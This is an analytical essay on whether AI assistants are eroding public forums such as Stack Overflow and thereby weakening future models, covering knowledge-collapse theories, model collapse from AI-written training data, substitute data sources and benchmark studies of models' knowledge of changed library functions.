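AI overviews lose some of the protection against spam that search rankings provide. Grossman and colleagues cite an estimate that over 97% of clicks go to the first page of results, so a spam page in sixtieth place does little harm in conventional search. An overview can draw on that page, and many of the websites that overviews cite come from outside the top 100 results. A spammer only needs the passage that best matches one of the assistant's queries, and no longer has to outrank the best page on the subject.

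A list of links also lets people see that sources disagree. Kirsten and colleagues tested questions that could have a yes, a no or a mixed answer. Google's first ten results all gave the same kind of answer for only 16% of these questions, while the AI systems gave a plain yes or no to 74%. When they asked the same questions again five minutes later, between 9% and 27% of the answers had changed, depending on the system.

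## Whether the loss of public answers weakens future models

Many of the pages that assistants draw on exist because somebody once asked a question in public. If assistants discourage people from asking, they may be using up their own supply of information. The argument has four steps:

1. Assistants rely on answers that people have posted in public.
2. Assistants reduce the number of new public answers.
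3. Nothing else adequately replaces those answers.
4. Later assistants therefore give worse answers, at least about new things.

The fall in new answers is well documented mainly for Stack Overflow, where new questions have dropped by 99% since ChatGPT came out.

### How much models rely on forums

Han and colleagues point out that Stack Exchange posts were a core part of the training data for LLaMA, an early family of models from Meta, and of The Pile, a public collection of training text. Leading developers then stopped disclosing what they train on. OpenAI's 2024 partnership with Stack Overflow suggests that OpenAI still valued the posts.

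A source's presence in the training data doesn't show how much it helped the model. *Perish or Flourish?* (2026) found that GPT-4o wrote working programs less often in OCaml and Haskell, two languages with little training text, than in Java. But those languages have less code and fewer tutorials as well as fewer forum threads, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the threads. The cleanest test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one of them without Stack Exchange, and compare their answers. That is expensive, and companies have little reason to publish the result.

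Forums also matter after training. An assistant that searches the web can't retrieve a thread that nobody wrote.

### Why harm could come late

Suppose a forum's stock of useful answers gains 100,000 a month and loses 1% a month as software changes. These numbers are only illustrative. The stock settles at 10 million, because 1% of 10 million is 100,000. If the inflow then falls by 90%, to 10,000 a month, the stock drifts towards 1 million. After *t* months it is

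*stock* = 1 million + 9 million × 0.99^*t*

| Time since the inflow fell | All useful answers | Answers less than two years old |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 million | 2.1 million |
| 2 years | 8.1 million | 0.2 million |
| 5 years | 5.9 million | 0.2 million |
| 10 years | 3.7 million | 0.2 million |

After two years the forum still has four-fifths of its useful answers. An assistant trained on them would do about as well as before on common programming questions, so its test scores would show little harm from the missing questions. But the number of recent answers has already fallen by 90%. This affects the assistant's answers about a library released last month almost immediately, but its answers about how Python numbers its lists only much later.

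The result depends heavily on how fast answers go out of date. If 5% did so each month, as might happen with a fast-changing web framework, the stock would start at 2 million and fall by 64% in two years.

The example overstates the harm by treating all answers as equally useful. Many of the questions people stopped asking on Stack Overflow were basic ones on well-covered topics, and a model that has trained on nine answers to a question gains little from a tenth.

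### Theories of knowledge collapse

A decline like this could lead to further decline. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, distinguish general knowledge, such as how a disease works, from knowledge of one's own situation, such as a patient's symptoms. A good decision needs both. People gain both by working on a problem, but only the knowledge of their own situation rewards them personally. An engineer who fixes a rare bug gets a working system, but posting a clear explanation on Stack Overflow would mostly benefit other people.

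General knowledge is therefore largely a by-product of people solving their own problems. An AI agent that solves the problem for them removes much of the reason to work at it, and the by-product shrinks too. In the model, general knowledge changes from one generation to the next according to

*X*(next) = 1 / (Σ² + 1 / (*X* + λ*Ie*))

Here *X* measures how precisely a community knows what everyone needs to know, *e* is each person's effort, *I* is the number of people who share their findings, and λ is how much general knowledge a unit of effort produces. Σ² is how fast the world changes, which makes old knowledge less useful. With the invented values Σ² = 0.1 and λ*Ie* = 5, *X* stays at 5. If effort falls by 90%, so that λ*Ie* = 0.5, *X* declines to 2 over several generations.

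In this calculation, effort falls once and then stays constant. In the full model it keeps falling, because people gain less from studying their own situation when they have less general knowledge to apply to it. Whether general knowledge can collapse to zero and stay there depends on the elasticity of effort, the percentage by which effort falls when its reward falls by 1%. If the elasticity is below 4, better AI advice lowers general knowledge but leaves it at a stable level above zero. Above 4, sufficiently accurate AI leads to collapse from any starting point, while less accurate AI leads to collapse only in communities that start with too little knowledge.

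An elasticity of 4 is high, since halving the reward would cut effort by about 94% (1 − 0.5⁴). *Cognitive Commons in the Age of Generative Intelligence* (2026) criticizes Acemoglu and colleagues for not measuring the actual elasticity. It can't be calculated from Stack Overflow's numbers without knowing how much the reward for asking fell. A 99% fall in questions implies an elasticity of 2 if the reward fell by 90%, but 6.6 if it only halved. Posting is also an imperfect measure of effort, because a programmer can learn from ChatGPT's reply without posting.

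*Cognitive Commons* also calls the assumption that AI can't create general knowledge increasingly hard to defend. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer this with a version of their model in which AI adds its own discoveries, as it can in areas such as games and formal proofs, where a computer can check the result. Knowledge then settles at a low level instead of zero. Robbins makes a different objection in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, that their model treats everyone in a generation as identical and doesn't let generations overlap. Real communities include people who enjoy explaining things and keep doing so when the rewards shrink, and a few of them can matter a great deal on a forum.

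The theory is limited as a guide to future assistants because it sets the accuracy of AI from outside. The AI gives equally good personal advice however little people know, so the model predicts a loss of human knowledge, with no effect on the AI itself. *Cognitive Debt* (2026) does let AI quality fall, using

*quality*(next) = *q* × (1 − γ*A*) / (1 + η*Ω*)

where *q* is the quality AI would otherwise have, *A* is how much people use AI, and *Ω* is how far they depend on it relative to what they know themselves. But the decline is an assumption. If γ is 0.3, for example, heavy use of AI costs up to 30% of its quality whatever companies do to replace the lost data.

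Acemoglu and colleagues find that people are best off with moderately accurate AI, and consider having a regulator make the AI's advice less precise. *Cognitive Commons* calls this politically and competitively infeasible, and patients would hardly accept deliberately worse medical advice. Acemoglu and colleagues also find that better sharing of people's discoveries always helps, which is easier to act on. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) finds that separate AI systems trained on particular topics reliably improve learning, while replacing them with one global system makes it worse in at least one respect.

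### Training on AI-written text

As people post fewer answers, AI-written text has spread to between a tenth and a third of English-language web pages, depending on the counting method. This raises the risk of model collapse, in which models lose quality and variety when they train repeatedly on the output of earlier models.

Ilia Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known in 2024 with experiments in which each model was trained on text generated by the previous one. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarises the two stages they described. Models first lose rare information, and later their output narrows until it no longer reflects the variety of the original data.

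Rare information can disappear when models train on other models' output. In an invented example, one sentence in a training set of 10,000 mentions an obscure bug, and each new model trains only on 10,000 sentences written by the previous one. Suppose that each model's probability of mentioning the bug in a sentence equals the bug's frequency in its training data. There is then a 37% chance that none of the first model's sentences mentions the bug, in which case later models cannot recover it. The chance that it has disappeared is about 73% after five generations and 84% after ten.

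Keeping the original 10,000 sentences in every training set prevents this particular loss. Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues responded with this argument in 2024, and *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that several studies support it. According to the review, collapse is inevitable when models train only on AI-written text, but adding that text to the real data instead of replacing the real data with it reduces the damage.

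This makes the original experiments a poor forecast, since companies have no reason to discard older web data. *ForTIFAI* (2025) uses a more realistic design, in which the share of real data falls from 100% to 15% over six stages. It counts the training rounds before performance drops below a set level.

Theorists still disagree about how much AI text in the training data it takes to harm a model. *Context Collapse* cites a proof that as little as 0.1% AI text can stop a model from improving as its training data grow. *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* (2026) concludes that models can keep improving even where AI text is common. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as model collapse. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) uses the term when a model does much worse than it would have with the same amount of natural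 data, so a model can collapse by that definition and still be better than its predecessor.

The 0.1% result also can't apply directly to commercial models, which have kept improving even though AI text makes up far more than 0.1% of the web. Companies filter their data and also improve models in other ways.

Languages with little text are probably most at risk. *The Stochastic Parrot in the Coal Mine* (2026) argues that AI-written pages can more easily outnumber real writing when there is little of it, and that the communities concerned rarely have the resources to collect more. Their languages and viewpoints are also the kind of rare information that models lose first.

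Training on old data preserves what models already know, but those data contain no information about a software library released next year. The optimistic result in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?* depends on a continuing supply of enough original material of sufficient quality, which must come from other sources if forums no longer provide it.

### Substitutes and who controls them

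So far, assistants have become better programmers while activity on Stack Overflow has fallen sharply. *LibEvoBench* (Cipollone, Titov and colleagues, 2026) tested models on functions in three popular Python libraries, PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. On functions that had changed between versions, GPT-4.1 scored 71.7 out of 100 and the newer GPT-5.4 scored 86.4. This is good evidence against a rapid decline in the models' programming ability, though they might have improved more if Stack Overflow had stayed busy.

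AI developers have several other sources of information:

| Substitute | Who controls it | Whether outsiders can check it |
|---|---|---|
| Official documentation | The people who maintain the software | Yes, where it is public |
| Running the code | Anyone who has the software | Yes, by running it again |
| Answers from paid experts | The AI company that pays them | Only if the company publishes them |
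| Synthetic training data | The developer that generates it | Only if the developer publishes it |
| Private chats | The AI company | No |

Documentation can replace some of what forums offered. In *NovelAPIBench*, Liu, Peng and colleagues (2026) gave a small open model 1,670 programming tasks, each built around a function that was new or had changed since December 2023. They kept only tasks that the model had failed three times without help, then gave it different kinds of information about the function. A written description of how the function worked raised the success rate to only 3.2%. The function's name and inputs raised it to 43.0%, its source code to 50.0%, and examples of its use to 67.2%.

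A usage example is roughly what a good Stack Overflow answer contains. In this study, a language model wrote the examples from the documentation, and the researchers ran them where they could. Liu and colleagues got lower scores with new examples that had not been used to build the tasks, but examples remained the most useful kind of information. The model also did worse when it had to find the information among many functions, even when the search returned the right one. One likely reason is that a model's older knowledge can conflict with the new instructions it is given, as Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe in *When LLMs Lag Behind*.

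Documentation is often incomplete. PyTorch has had a feature called torch.Size since its earliest releases, but it did not appear in the official documentation until July 2024. Forum threads were useful partly because they covered such gaps and cases where software doesn't do what its documentation says.

Running the code catches calls that fail. But Cipollone and colleagues explain that a model unaware of a library change often uses a familiar function that still works, so nothing prompts it to look for a better one. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 a web search tool for 16,444 PyTorch tasks, each of which stated the library version, and it never searched.

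Synthetic data made from code can teach a model much about unfamiliar software. *Unseen-Codebases-Domain Data Synthesis and Training Based on Code Graphs* (2026) generated training examples from programs the model had not encountered. For one program, leaving out the examples that combined several functions cut the success rate from 55.2% to 25.5%. The study doesn't show how these examples compare with human answers, which can also include what people learned by using the software.

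Companies can pay experts to write answers. *From Competition to Collaboration* (Fono, Ziser and Ben-Porat, 2026) calls the cost prohibitive, but that depends on who is paying. If each answer cost $50, a figure chosen only for illustration, answering as many questions as Stack Overflow received in November 2022 would cost about $5.5 million a month, or $65 million a year. A university couldn't afford that, but OpenAI probably could, since its agreement with News Corp alone was reportedly worth around $50 million a year.

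AI companies can learn from private chats which questions to pay people to answer. A user who pastes in an error message, tries the suggested fix and comes back with another error has shown that the first answer was wrong. The chat may still lack the solution, because a user who then solves the problem alone has no reason to report it.

If these substitutes work, losing public answers may do little harm to the largest companies' assistants but much more to everyone else's. Developers of open models can't use OpenAI's chats or hire experts on the same scale. Mistakes would also be harder for outsiders to correct, because they can't see or comment on a wrong answer in a private training set.

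### Sending the model's questions to a forum

Fono and colleagues propose a way to keep the answers public. An AI company would regularly send a forum questions that its model handles badly, and the forum would publish the ones it wanted. The company would get expert answers to train on, and the forum would get interesting questions. No money would change hands, because with payment, volunteers might resent someone else being paid for their work, and the forum might become dependent on its sponsor.

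The two sides want different questions. The company's value for a question, in their simulation, is its perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts its text. The forum's value is the number of views. If both sides revealed everything, they could choose the questions that maximise

*U*(company) × *U*(forum)

where each *U* is the total value to that side. Neither side would want to do this in practice, since a company's list of hard questions would expose its model's weaknesses.

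The researchers simulated weekly exchanges using about 396,000 real questions posted on five Stack Exchange sites between July 2024 and July 2025. Each week, the company could submit up to 100 questions and the forum could publish up to 50. A question's perplexity was almost unrelated to its views (average correlation −0.064), so a company that sent its hardest questions, those with the highest perplexity, had many rejected. It did better when it multiplied each question's perplexity by its estimated chance of publication. For example, a question with a perplexity of 200 and a 10% chance is worth 20, and a question with a perplexity of 60 and an 80% chance is worth 48.

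| How the company chooses | Company's share of its ideal value | Forum's share of its ideal value |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 14–16% | 37% |
| Highest perplexity | 38–50% | 25–31% |
| Perplexity × chance of publication | 51–63% | 59–70% |

The ranges cover three small open models. Fono and colleagues think the shares are underestimates, because they compared each side with its best result across several ways of cooperating.

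The simulation did not train a model on any answers, so its assumption that the questions with the highest perplexity teach the most is untested. A model may also predict a question badly because the question is badly written. The scheme's fifty extra questions a week would be more than a fifth of what Stack Overflow received in September 2026, but the experts who could answer them may have left by now.

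Companies also have a reason to refuse, because a competitor could train on the public answers without contributing any questions, whereas answers from paid experts stay private.

### Tests on newer material

The direct test is whether assistants know less about things that appeared after public discussion declined. Several studies come close, but they mostly measure how a topic's newness affects what assistants know about it.

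Models do worse on questions written after their training cutoff. In *Beyond Code Snippets*, GPT-4o's average score fell from 6.97 on older Stack Overflow questions to 5.97 on questions from after the cutoff, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 6.59 to 5.44. In *Perish or Flourish?*, GPT-4o's success rate on Java tasks fell from 52.0% to 32.8%. These declines would probably have happened even if the forums had stayed busy.

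*LLM Evaluation is a Forecasting Problem* (2026) shows that training on old text and testing on new text lowers performance more than the reverse. Letting models look up information may not make up for this. *Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs* (2026) cites a 2025 study in which accuracy fell substantially for questions from 2020 to 2024, even when the models could retrieve documents. These results support the claim that models need fresh material, but they don't show that it has to come from forums.

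Cipollone and colleagues come closest to a direct test, because some of the models they tested have training data that ends after the release of every library version in the test. Scores on functions that had never changed were about the same for old and new versions, while scores on changed functions fell as the versions got newer. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 on PyTorch, the gap between unchanged and changed functions grew from 5.6 points on the oldest version to 11.5 on the newest. Giving the model more time to reason raised its scores but hardly changed this pattern.

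Cipollone and colleagues attribute the gap to the amount of code that had accumulated for each version by the time of training. This fits the argument about lost answers, but the gap would also appear without any loss, because a version released last year has had less time to accumulate code and forum threads than one released five years ago. They did not measure forum activity.

Medicine shows a similar pattern. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) found that models' accuracy on medical guidelines fell steadily as the guidelines became more recent, with no sharp drop where the training data ended. Medical guidelines never depended on Stack Overflow, so newness is probably enough to produce much of the decline.

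A better test would hold constant the time between a function's change and the model's training. Researchers could compare how well a model trained in 2022 knew functions that changed in 2021 with how well a model trained in 2026 knows functions that changed in 2025. Comparing each result with the same model's score on unchanged functions would partly control for general improvement in models. If the newer model had the larger gap, the decline in public discussion would be a plausible cause, particularly if the gap had grown most for libraries whose users had stopped posting in public.

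The closest available evidence is against such a weakening, since GPT-5.5 has a narrower gap between changed and unchanged functions than earlier models. But that evidence covers PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy, which are among the most widely used Python libraries and have extensive documentation and plenty of public code. Any harm from lost answers would probably appear first in questions about small libraries, where a few forum threads may have been the only explanation of how something worked.
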